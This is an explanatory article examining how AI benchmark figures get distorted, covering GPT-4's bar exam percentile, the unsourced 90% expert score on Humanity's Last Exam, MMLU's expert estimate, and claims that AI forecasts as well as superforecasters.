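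Later writers have sometimes repeated the estimates as if they were measurements. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) correctly cites Martínez for the 68th, 45th and 15th percentiles, but reports that GPT-4 "achieved" the first two. It doesn't mention that one comes from a published chart and the other from a reconstructed curve.

### The dispute over the essays

Martínez also checked the score by running GPT-4 through the multiple-choice exam 50 times. It answered 75.6% of the questions correctly on average, almost the same as the original 75.7%. When he varied the prompt further, it affected the score more than it had in those runs. A bare request to answer the question gave 70.9%, and a prompt with worked examples gave 79.5%. Among first-time takers, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles on this part of the exam.

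He could not confirm the essay score in the same way, and he had three complaints about the grading. Official graders follow a detailed rubric for each question, whereas Katz and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with sample answers whose own grades are unknown. Official graders are also trained to mark the exam, and the two authors who graded GPT-4's essays did not report any such training. Finally, official graders mark 30 practice essays without knowing who wrote them, to make sure they apply the same standard. The two authors knew they were grading GPT-4, though they also sent blinded samples to colleagues, who gave the same grades or higher.

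These are good reasons to distrust the exact score, but weaker evidence that it was too high. Martínez suspects it was, partly because GPT-4 did poorly on other writing tests, including two in English literature and composition. The conversion into points adds further uncertainty. An average of 4.2 out of 6 became 84 of the 120 essay points by simple proportion, while real examiners scale written scores to the multiple-choice scores. Scaling could have raised or lowered GPT-4's total.

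Small errors in the essay score can change the percentile a lot, because many candidates have scores close together. If GPT-4 had scored 131 instead of 140 on the written part, it would have fallen from the 42nd percentile of first-time takers to the 24th on that part, and from the 62nd to about the 52nd on the whole exam.

### The replies

Katz and Bommarito rejected the criticism in Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They called the 90th percentile conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have set law students back. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters.

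Neither argument deals with the repeat takers. Discarding high essay scores affects GPT-4's total, but the dispute was about whom to compare that total with. The July chart that gives the 68th percentile also dates from before the pandemic.

The two researchers told Reuters that they would clear up "points of confusion" in the final paper. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, keep the score of 297. They acknowledge that they could not reproduce the official grading process but say they tried to grade conservatively, and they invite readers to judge the answers. They also report that OpenAI checked GPT-4's training data and found none of their test questions in it.

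### What stood

Martínez accepts that GPT-4 very probably passed. Its score of 298 is 28 points above the most common pass mark, 270, and 25 above the highest. It earned 158 points on multiple choice and 140 on the written answers, so it would have failed at 270 only if the written answers had earned fewer than 112. Under the team's conversion, 112 points corresponds to an average grade of about 3.4, while GPT-4's average was 4.2. The graders would have had to overgrade its answers by more than 0.8 points on average, which is a large error, and the outside readers' grades make it less likely.

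GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 also remains large. OpenAI had put the older model at about the 10th percentile, but Martínez puts it at about the 2nd among first-time takers. The gain shrinks from about 80 percentile points to about 60, but GPT-3.5 failed badly and GPT-4, one generation later, passed comfortably.

### Legal exams since then

GPT-4's result is now more than three years old, and newer models do much better on some legal exams. *Are LLMs Court-Ready? (2025)* compared models with the top human scorers on four multiple-choice exams in India, including tests for law school admission and judicial posts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human score on all four. But on written papers for advocates, all five graders gave the human answers a higher total. Three of the five scored Gemini higher on one paper, about advocacy and ethics. On another, the graders' marks for the human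 answers ranged from 69 to 98, which shows how much an essay score can depend on who marks it.

In Taiwan, candidates must finish in roughly the top third to pass the bar exam. *TW-LegalBench (2026)* found that five models reached the required score, and GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3-235B scored close to the average of the people admitted. No model passed the separate exam for judges and prosecutors. Other language models graded the written answers, so the results have some of the same uncertainty as GPT-4's essay scores.

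Language models took longer to pass Japan's bar exam in its original format, in which one question can combine several statements that the candidate must all judge correctly. In January, *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination (2026)* reported the first language model system to pass, though only on the multiple-choice part. By October, a much smaller open model in *XLaw-JP-27B (2026)* scored 129 points on the 2024 exam, 34 more than a specially trained GPT-4.1. Letting the model answer repeatedly and take a vote added 10 to 15 points to its score.

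The models' scores differ more on full legal opinions. In *GPBam (2026)*, a November test on German public law, Claude Opus 5 scored 76 out of 100 and Gemini 3.7 Flash 67, while the other 30 models scored below 44. Developers now also test models on longer legal assignments. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report from Thomson Reuters, lists a score of 86.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 on the Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark. Its table compares models only with one another, so readers can't use it to work out what percentage of lawyers any of them would beat.

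## The 90% expert score on Humanity's Last Exam, and how numbers lose their sources

Writers often state that human experts score about 90% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions, but no known measurement supports that number. GPT-4's bar exam percentile was at least based on real test takers, although they were an unusually weak group. The 90% figure also differs from that percentile in making AI look bad rather than good.

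### How the exam chose its questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the test. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. The questions cover more than a hundred subjects. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports, and another asks which closed syllables a line of Biblical Hebrew contains. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short, exact answer.

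Before contributors could submit a question, they had to try it on the leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. A question with an exact answer qualified only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test and went on to human reviewers.

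Because of this filter, a low score at launch is weak evidence of how models compare with people. Suppose a model and a specialist would each get half of a large pool of questions right, independently of each other. If you keep only the questions the model got wrong, the model scores 0% and the specialist still scores 50%, although they did equally well on the whole pool. On the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that such low scores are "partially by design".

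The filter affects later models less directly, because they weren't used to choose the questions. In January 2026, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the question writers published an updated account of the exam in *Nature*. That paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, gives GPT-5 a score of 25.3%. By August, the best score on the official leaderboard was 46.44%.

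### Tracing the 90%

The earliest known appearance of the 90% figure is in an August 2025 article on the website of Galileo, which sells software for evaluating AI. In *Why AI Still Score Low on Humanity's Last Exam*, Bronsdon (2025) writes that human experts reach nearly 90%, and he attributes the figure to the benchmark's own research findings. He also calls the people who took the test "human grad students", but doesn't say how many there were or which questions they answered.

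The article's other numbers contradict one another. Bronsdon writes that the best models score below 30% and that no system has reached half the human score, but also that GPT-4 and Claude score above 80% "on identical questions" and, further down, that the newest models score 79 to 87%.

These contradictions suggest that someone may have confused Humanity's Last Exam with MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, although nothing in the article proves it. Models such as GPT-4 do score above 80% on MMLU, and the paper that introduced the benchmark puts expert performance at 89.8%. A claim that experts score nearly 90% and GPT-4 more than 80% would be roughly right about MMLU.

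The number next appears in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), an article by IntuitionLabs, a consultancy for drug companies. The article opens by saying that subject-matter experts score around 90%, but later says that the study reports no comparable human score and warns against comparing models with "an invented overall human score". IntuitionLabs updated the article in August 2026 and may have added the warning then without removing the earlier claim.

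IntuitionLabs evidently used Galileo's article. IntuitionLabs attributes the sentence "These numbers tell a story you can't ignore" to Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, but Bronsdon wrote it in his own voice in Galileo's article. IntuitionLabs may well have taken the 90% from there too. It also notes that its documents may contain AI-generated text, which can include errors.

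The number reached a much larger readership in February 2026, when Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reported, without naming a source, that human experts score around 90% "in their respective domains". The article also discusses the *Nature* paper at length, so a reader could easily assume the number came from there.

*Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026), a November article on the website Auton AI News, mentions *Nature* and gives the 90% in the next sentence, again with no source. Voss subtracts the best score without tools, 46.9%, from 90% and calls the gap of more than 40 points the most direct measure available of where AI reasoning stands. The AI scores in that comparison date from April. Using one of them, GPT-5.5 Pro's 57.2% with tools, would shrink the gap to about 33 points even if the 90% were right.

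Not everyone repeats the figure. Steel.dev's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark registry entry, lists the human score as "N/A". Neuroscience News' *Humanity’s Last Exam* claims that "humans excel" at the test. This comparison also lacks a measurement, but at least it doesn't include an invented percentage.

### What the exam's creators measured

Phan and colleagues report no human score, and neither do the main text and methods section of the *Nature* version. The closest thing to a human test in either paper is an audit in which students from top American universities worked through samples of 200 questions to find faulty ones. Neither paper reports how many questions the students answered correctly.

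The ordinary reviewers didn't take the exam either. They had graduate degrees in their fields, but their instructions gave three to five minutes as the average time for a review and didn't require them to check a solution if that would take more than five minutes. Their main job was to judge whether a question was clear, original and difficult enough.

The creators did encourage the comparison, though. In the abstracts of both versions, they state that the low scores highlight a gap between models and "the expert human frontier", and in both papers they describe the exam as a clear measurement of that gap. Measuring it would take a score for human experts as well as for models, and the papers include only the models' scores. The contributors' knowledge is some evidence of what people can do, since presumably at least one person knew the answer to each question. But the contributors were about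 a thousand specialists, each answering questions of their own choice, so we can't tell how any of them would do on the others' questions.

"Experts score 90%" is also incomplete as a claim. Nobody is an expert in both Tiberian Hebrew and bird anatomy, so a tester would have to decide who counts as an expert on each question. A mathematician who works on statistics might fail most of the questions about category theory. If the tester matched people to questions very closely, the score could be high, and if "mathematics" counted as a single domain, it could be far lower. (How to collect a human baseline is a matter for the section on reporting standards.)

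Results on a similar test also make 90% look high. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, specialists answering questions in their own fields average about 70%. The two tests differ in many ways, but Humanity's Last Exam was designed to be harder than existing tests.

### Disagreement about the answers

An expert can lose points for a correct answer if the official answer is wrong, so the number of wrong official answers limits how high experts could score.

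Phan and colleagues estimate an "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4% for the public questions. They audited 200 questions, removed or revised questions with the kinds of faults they found, and then audited another 200. When an auditor objected to an answer, the question's author could reply. If the estimate rests on the second sample alone, its 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 21%. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%.

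Let *e* be the share of questions with a wrong official answer, *a* the expert's accuracy on the sound questions, and *b* how often the expert happens to give the same wrong answer as the official one. The expert's score is then

score = *a*(1 − *e*) + *be*.

If the expert never matches a wrong answer, *b* is 0 and the results are as follows.

| Share of wrong official answers | Highest possible score | Accuracy on sound questions needed to score 90% |
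|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% |
| 5% | 95% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 90% | 100% |
| 15.4% | 84.6% | impossible |
| 18% | 82% | impossible |

The last two rows don't show that experts can't score 90%, because an auditor who rejects an answer may be the one who is wrong. Phan and colleagues describe cases in which only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. Some contributors also based questions on their own unpublished experiments, which an outsider can't easily check. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, while a reviewer may have been looking for an answer that is correct without qualification.

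The rate also depends on how you count objections. In the review of biology, chemistry and health, counting every question to which even one expert objected would raise the rate from 18% to 25%. That is closer to the result of an outside check in July 2025 by four researchers at the science lab FutureHouse, who concluded that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. The exam's creators have an interest in the lower number, but they have a good argument for it, since one objection is weak evidence when the question is obscure.

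An expert who makes no mistakes can reach 90% only if at most 10% of the official answers are wrong. That would be true if no more than about 65% of the disputed answers were real errors (10/15.4). An expert could also gain points by sharing a question writer's misconception. If all the disputed answers were wrong, an otherwise perfect expert would still reach 90% by matching about 35% of them.

The 90% could still be true despite the disagreement rate, but only if the experts were nearly perfect on the sound questions or many of the disputed answers are right after all. It would also be wrong to subtract 15.4% from 100% and report that experts score 84.6%. The 15.4% is a rate of objections to the answer key, so the 84.6% would be a new unsourced figure for a test score that nobody obtained.

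### What HLE-Verified found

A larger check, done at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, produced more worrying results. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its worked solution, and several AI models tried each question repeatedly. Alibaba's own experts then accepted 668 questions without changes, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain.

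About half of the 1,832 questions that did not pass at first had valid answers, so it would be a misreading to say that 46% of the exam is wrong, or 73%, which counts every question that didn't pass unchanged. Some revisions corrected only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, and others fixed notation. The "uncertain" label often reflects the limits of the reviewers' expertise. They revised questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and set aside questions in other fields if they couldn't settle the answer with confidence.

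The results allow a rough estimate of how many questions had changes that affected scoring. GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, but only 9.95 points on the exam as a whole. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions made up 9.95/38.04, or about 26%, of the exam. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the six other models in the results table, and 24% and 29% for the other two. These tests used only the questions without images.

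If the answers to all of those questions had been wrong, an expert who never matched a wrong answer could have scored at most 74%. But a change to the wording doesn't always mean the old answer was wrong. In computer science, nearly 95% of the wording faults were problems of format or notation.

Zhai and colleagues give an example that also shows how hard it can be to tell an error from a disagreement. In speculative decoding, one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. One exam question was how often the second model accepts the draft if both are the same model. The official answer was less than 100%, because rounding errors differ slightly between calculations on a graphics chip. The revised answer is exactly 100%, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who had watched such a system run might have given the original answer.

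Other faults leave less room for argument. In one chemistry question, incorrect molecular masses made the problem impossible to solve as written.

The gains are strong evidence that the original exam underrated models. Models scored between 8% and 20% on the questions whose wording or answers were later changed, and between 43% and 52% after the revisions. Minor edits would be unlikely to raise scores that much. But AI models helped find suspect answers and suggest corrections, so the revised answers may favour what models tend to say. Alibaba also makes the Qwen models, one of which is in the results table, though that model gained no more than its competitors.

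If anyone had tested human experts on the exam, they would have lost points to the same faults. This makes the comparison in the news articles even less reliable, because the model's score comes from an exam with many faulty answers and no one has tied the human score to any set of questions.

### The 89.8% on MMLU

Dan Hendrycks was also the lead author of MMLU, a benchmark released in 2020 with nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from nutrition to international law. Unlike Humanity's Last Exam, it came with an expert score, 89.8%, and an explanation of where that number came from.

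Hendrycks and his colleagues tested crowd workers without special training, who got 34.5% of the questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. But the researchers only estimated the expert score. Some of MMLU's questions came from real exams with published results. For the medical licensing questions, for example, they used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile, which was about 87%. Where they had no such data, they made what they called an educated guess. The average over all the subjects was 89.8%.

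This is a reasonable way to get a rough idea of what is possible, and the paper was open about it. But the number describes an imaginary team with a top performer in each subject. It isn't the score of an average expert, and no single person would be at the 95th percentile in medicine, law and physics. The decimal place also makes the number look more precise than it is, since it is partly guesswork.

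On 6 December 2023, Google announced its Gemini models and wrote that Gemini Ultra, with a score of 90.0%, was "the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU". The technical report gave the score as 90.04% and compared it with 89.8%, which "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced the benchmark, had given as an estimate of expert performance. The announcement described exceeding that estimate as outperforming human experts.

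Gemini Ultra's lead over the human estimate was 0.24 points. With about 14,000 test questions, the 95% confidence interval for the model's score is half a point either way, so a lead this small could be chance even if the expert score were exact. The lead also depended on the test method. Google had the model produce 32 answers with written reasoning for each question, then used the majority answer if enough of them agreed. With the more usual method of showing the model five solved examples, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, well below the human estimate and below the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4.

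MMLU has wrong answers too. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked thousands of its questions and estimated that 6.49% contain errors. If a perfect test-taker lost a point on every faulty question, they would score about 93.5%, so 89.8% is possible but close to the maximum. Current models also score around 90%, so the differences between them may have as much to do with faulty questions as with knowledge.

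Readers could at least trace the 89.8% to a paper that explains it, see that Google's claim relied on an estimate, and decide how much weight to give it. Nobody can do that with the 90% for Humanity's Last Exam, which may be more or less accurate than the MMLU estimate.

### How claims change as people repeat them

Researchers have studied how claims in science gain authority without new evidence. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, a 2009 paper in the *BMJ* by the neurologist Steven Greenberg, examined the belief that beta amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, is produced in the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis and damages those muscles. Greenberg gathered all the English-language papers in PubMed that addressed this belief and mapped which of them cited which. He found 242 papers and 675 citations, and counted 220,553 chains of citations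 that supported the belief.

Those citation paths led to very little data. Of the 214 citations to papers with original data on the question, 94% went to four papers that supported the belief, and the rest went to six papers with data that weakened or contradicted it. Many of the other papers were reviews or had no data of their own on the question, so they added citations but no evidence. Greenberg found the same pattern in applications for research grants.

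He also named several ways citations can make an unsupported claim look supported. A "dead end" citation points to a paper that contains nothing about the claim. Bronsdon's reference to the benchmark's research findings appears to be one. In "transmutation", a hypothesis becomes a fact merely because later papers cite it as one. Something similar happened to the MMLU estimate when Google wrote of outperforming human experts.

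Greenberg chose a single belief that he had reason to doubt, so his study shows that this can happen but not how often. He also mapped citations between scientific papers, which usually state their sources. News articles and posts often don't, so anyone mapping how the 90% figure spread would have to guess at some of the links.

Exaggeration can also begin in a university's own press release. In a 2014 study in the *BMJ*, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases on health research from 20 leading British universities with the papers they described and with 668 news stories. Forty per cent of the press releases gave more direct advice to readers than the paper did. A third made a stronger claim about cause and effect, and 36% of those on animal research drew stronger conclusions about people.

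The news stories mostly followed the press releases.

| Type of exaggeration | Stories with it when the press release had it | Stories with it when the press release did not |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animal research | 86% | 10% |

The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Some findings may be easy for anyone to exaggerate. But the differences are large enough that many journalists probably copied claims from the press release without checking them against the paper. Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated press releases got more coverage, so the universities had little to lose by being accurate.

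Social media posts seem to distort scientific findings more often than news reports do. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl et al., 2024) paired findings from papers with reports of them in news articles and tweets. Annotators rated 1,600 instances for how certain, general and sensational they were, and for what they claimed about causes. Distortions were frequent but often subtle, such as leaving out a "may" or extending a conclusion to a wider group. A post like this can cite a real study, and perhaps give the right number, while making a slightly different claim from the study's.

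Language models can make similar changes when they summarise research. In a 2025 study, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee checked whether 4,900 summaries by ten models drew broader conclusions than the scientific texts they summarised. For example, a model might turn "the treatment was effective in this trial" into "the treatment is effective". DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human writers.

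Those models are old, and the results may not hold for current ones. The study also tested summaries of a text the model was given. When someone asks a model how well experts do on Humanity's Last Exam, it may have only articles like Galileo's to draw on, and a faithful summary of those would still contain the 90% figure.

### "95% of AI pilots fail"

Another unflattering number about AI spread in a similar way in 2025, with MIT's name attached. *How "95%" escaped into the world* traces the claim that 95% of organisations see no measurable effect of generative AI on profit and loss. The claim appeared in *Fortune*, the *Financial Times* and *The Economist*, often credited to MIT or its Media Lab. The original report, *The GenAI Divide*, came from a project called NANDA, which was then connected to a Media Lab research group. The report carries MIT's logo but never mentions the Media Lab.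 It drew on interviews with people at 52 organisations, 153 survey responses from senior leaders and a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, which is a thin basis for a claim about organisations in general. The popular version, that 95% of AI pilots fail, also changes what the report counted. For AI tools built for a specific task, 60% of organisations had evaluated one, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into regular use. By those numbers, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, and most of the other 95% never ran one. Many more organisations, about 40%, reported deploying a general-purpose chatbot. Toby Stuart, of the Haas School of Business at Berkeley, has used the 95% figure as an example of how prestige can turn a weak claim into an accepted truth.

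## Claims that AI forecasts better than people, 2024 to 2026

A forecaster gives probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, such as a 70% chance that a party will win an election. In 2024, four papers reported that language models could do this about as well as people, or better. Their numbers came from real tests, unlike the 90% expert score on Humanity's Last Exam. But critics found that some of those tests were small, used weak human opponents, or let the models see signs of the outcome. AI systems have since improved so much that anyone who repeats the 2024 criticism today is also likely to be wrong.

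### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities. For each of *n* questions, let *p* be the probability the forecaster gave to the event, and let *o* be 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Then

Brier score = ((*p*₁ − *o*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *o*₂)² + … + (*p*ₙ − *o*ₙ)²) / *n*.

The Brier score is the average squared error of a set of probability forecasts, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates and a 30% chance that a minister will resign. The bank cuts rates and the minister stays. The squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so the Brier score is 0.065. Someone who said 95% and 60% was closer on the rate cut but scores 0.181, because their squared error on the minister is 0.36. A forecaster who knew every answer in advance would score 0, and one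 who always said 50% would score 0.25.

Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Lower scores are better, and someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect 0.21 by saying 70% (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²), but 0.30 by saying 100%. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% doesn't reward honesty in this way, because 51% and 99% earn the same credit.

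The score means little unless you know the questions, since anyone can get close to 0 on easy ones, such as whether the sun will rise. Small differences in score can also matter. On the site Good Judgment Open, the combined forecasts of all participants averaged 0.195, and those of superforecasters, people selected for their forecasting record, averaged 0.146.

### Whom the AI has to beat

Untrained individuals are the easiest forecasters to beat, and a crowd is much harder to beat because taking the median of its members' forecasts partly cancels out their errors. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's combined forecast has ranked in the top ten on the leaderboard for every two-year period since 2016.

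Superforecasters became known through the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The company Good Judgment now sells their forecasts and owns the trademark on the word. Hatch, of Good Judgment, writes in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that candidates must answer at least 100 questions before the company will consider them. Metaculus has its own group of top forecasters, called Pros. Hatch objects to treating the two groups as the same, partly because superforecasters work in teams.

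Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts these opponents on one scale. Guessing 50% every time scores −20, the average human 0, the wisdom of crowds 25 and professional superforecasters 35. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, warns that he guessed some of the numbers with "napkin-math", so the order is more reliable than the gaps between scores.

### The four papers of 2024

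FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, reviewed all four papers on the forum LessWrong in September 2024. It began by disclosing a conflict of interest, since much of its work would be obsolete if a simple program built around a language model could forecast at a superhuman level. Readers can still check most of its objections against the numbers in the papers.

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, by Schoenegger, Tetlock and two colleagues, compared the median forecast of 12 language models with a human crowd on 31 questions. According to the abstract, the two were "not statistically different", but with so few questions, a test can easily miss a real difference. In an analysis they hadn't registered in advance, the researchers also treated two forecasters as equally good if their Brier scores were within 0.081 of each other. The human crowd scored 0.19, so by this standard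 it was no better than someone who says 50% every time, which gives a score of 0.25. Superforecasters and ordinary participants would also count as equally good, because their scores differ by 0.049, even though Tetlock's work on superforecasters is about that difference.

Nine of the 12 models also had no internet access, so the median forecast would usually not reflect recent news. When FutureSearch used the paper's prompt in ChatGPT to ask whether Israel and Hamas would make peace before the end of the year, GPT-4o didn't check whether they already had.

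FutureSearch considered *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, by Halawi and colleagues, by far the best of the four. Their system searched for news before forecasting, and its average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.179, against 0.149 for the crowds on competitive forecasting sites. In the abstract, the researchers describe the system as nearing the crowd, and it did beat the crowd in some settings. But elsewhere they call a difference of more than 0.02 a large margin, and the crowd led by 0.03. The measurement was sound, and the dispute was about how to describe it.

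In *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting*, Hsieh and colleagues compared their system with prices on Manifold, a site where people bet on events. They used questions that would resolve within two weeks. FutureSearch suspected that many of these had attracted few bettors, which would make the prices a weak human baseline. The human forecasts were from 15 April 2024, but the model was run at an unspecified later date, when more information was available. In the sample of the system's reasoning that FutureSearch examined, the model had failed to find relevant data and relied on made-up base rates (how often such events usually happen).

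In *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, Long Phan, Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues at the Center for AI Safety described a bot called FiveThirtyNine. It used GPT-4o to search for news articles, read them, weigh arguments for and against, and produce a probability. On 177 past questions from Metaculus, its forecasts did slightly better than the crowd's. A Twitter thread with the claim that AI "can predict the future at a superhuman level" drew more than half a million views within two days.

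The bot beat the crowd only after the researchers adjusted its raw probabilities. FutureSearch asked whether the bot would still have won if the researchers had adjusted the crowd's forecasts the same way.

Some readers also misunderstood which humans the AI was compared with. When the blog Marginal Revolution posted the abstract by Halawi and colleagues, one commenter wrote that humans are "notably terrible" at forecasting, and another called the crowd's success rate "a pretty low bar". Both seem to have been thinking of the average person, whom the crowd easily beats.

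### The re-run and the replies

Danny Halawi, the lead author of the more careful paper, tried the Center for AI Safety's method on other questions and reported that the result did not replicate. The public version of the bot also gave some strange answers. In mid-September 2024, it gave a 65% chance that the dollar would be worth at least 0.935 euros at some point before October. Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 1%, and the dollar was then worth about 0.90 euros. A few bad answers can't establish the bot's average accuracy, but Halawi's result is stronger evidence.

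The Center's researchers did not withdraw the claim. One of them replied that he had screened out articles with later information more strictly than the critics assumed, and Hendrycks defended the word "superhuman".

FutureSearch also made a mistake when it accused the researchers of using five random users' forecasts as the human baseline. It removed the accusation after commenters pointed out that it had misread the paper. Another commenter thought its definition of "superhuman" was unfairly strict, because it required an AI to beat the crowd consistently on many randomly selected questions, and the crowd outperforms nearly every individual. FutureSearch answered that a few people do perform at roughly that level, and that the crowd was the papers' own benchmark.

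The company concluded that AI could already forecast better than average or even experienced forecasters, but that no autonomous system was likely to be nearly as accurate as the crowd or the top 2% of Metaculus users.

### How the outcome leaks into a test on past events

A forecast about next year takes a year to score, so researchers often use a backtest, in which they ask the model about events that have already happened and try to limit it to what people knew at the time. The answers can easily leak to the model in such a test.

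*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this can happen. One is that the choice of questions can reveal the answers. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a backtest run in 2025 includes this question, the answer must be no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions used by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, as had at least 10% of those in another dataset.

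Researchers who write questions from old news articles have a related problem, because the news mostly reports things that happened. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask that beforehand. Even simple classifiers correctly answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the same dataset by picking up on such patterns. The paper's bad examples include another dataset with similar faults, which Paleka had helped to create.

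Search engines are also bad at excluding later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo and limited the results to January through September 2024. One page supposedly dated 14 January highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Publishers update pages without changing the date, and old articles can have new comments or sidebars.

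Search results can hint at later events even when every page is correctly dated. When the team searched for "wuhan" and asked for results from before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology was prominent, although it became world-famous only during the pandemic. The search engine appeared to have ranked old pages using later information. The filter in *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters* discarded articles that obviously contained later information, but such a filter can't remove clues that come from the ranking.

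A model's training data may extend past the cutoff its developer states. OpenAI gave October 2023 as GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff, and the model initially replied that it had no information about any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. That date could have been a guess, since newspapers were discussing the visit in October, so it doesn't prove that the training data included later events.

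Paleka and colleagues do not estimate how much these leaks raised each system's score. Removing 3.8% of the questions from the test by Halawi and colleagues would probably change little, and their system lost to the crowd anyway. But if a system beats the crowd narrowly, a few leaked answers could account for its whole lead.

### Why a good test score may not carry over

Even without leakage, a model can match people by copying them. People began betting on Manifold in May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that looks up the market's price and repeats it will score as well as the market, but it would be no help on a question that nobody had forecast.

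Leaderboards can also reward gambling. Suppose 100 questions about American politics in 2025 all depend on who wins the presidency, and in 2023 the two candidates seem equally likely to win. A forecaster who says 50% on every question gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens (lower is better). One who answers as if a particular candidate were certain to win scores either 0 or 1. That averages 0.5, which is much worse, but this forecaster has an even chance of topping the leaderboard. Honest forecasts get the best Brier score on average, but 100 questions that all depend on one election are too few independent events for that average to show.

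Questions on forecasting sites reflect what competitive forecasters find interesting, and Paleka and colleagues see little evidence that success on these questions carries over to other subjects.

The safest test uses questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. The main evidence from 2026 comes from such tests, so the leakage that undermined the earlier claims can't explain the newer results, though copying still might.

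### "The AI superforecasters are here"

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, tests AI systems' forecasts of future events against the outcomes. The institute opened it to outside teams in October 2025. The statistician Nate Silver had recently predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. Superforecasters still ranked first in the first results with outside entries, according to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds.

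In July 2026, Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI superforecasters had nearly arrived. Some of his evidence is anecdotal, such as a founder's claim that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. People whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it. Alexander himself notes that a bot can profit from speed, by betting on hundreds of markets a week, even if its judgement is no better than that of the best people.

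He also asked two AI systems how likely it was that colds would become half as common by 2040. Their estimates were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5 to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three estimates could be wrong in the same way.

Alexander's better evidence came from contests. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had about 50 questions, humans took the top two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. He also extended Metaculus's trend line for ordinary models and added nine months of progress for systems with a specialised harness, which put the best AI at about 31 points, compared with 36 for the top professionals. He concluded, more modestly than his title suggests, that the best bots and the best people were too close to tell apart, with bots perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead in everything else.

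His article describes FutureSearch as a company that claims to beat the stock market. In 2024 the company had a commercial interest in doubting such claims by others, but now it benefits commercially if people believe its own.

Two weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were close behind.

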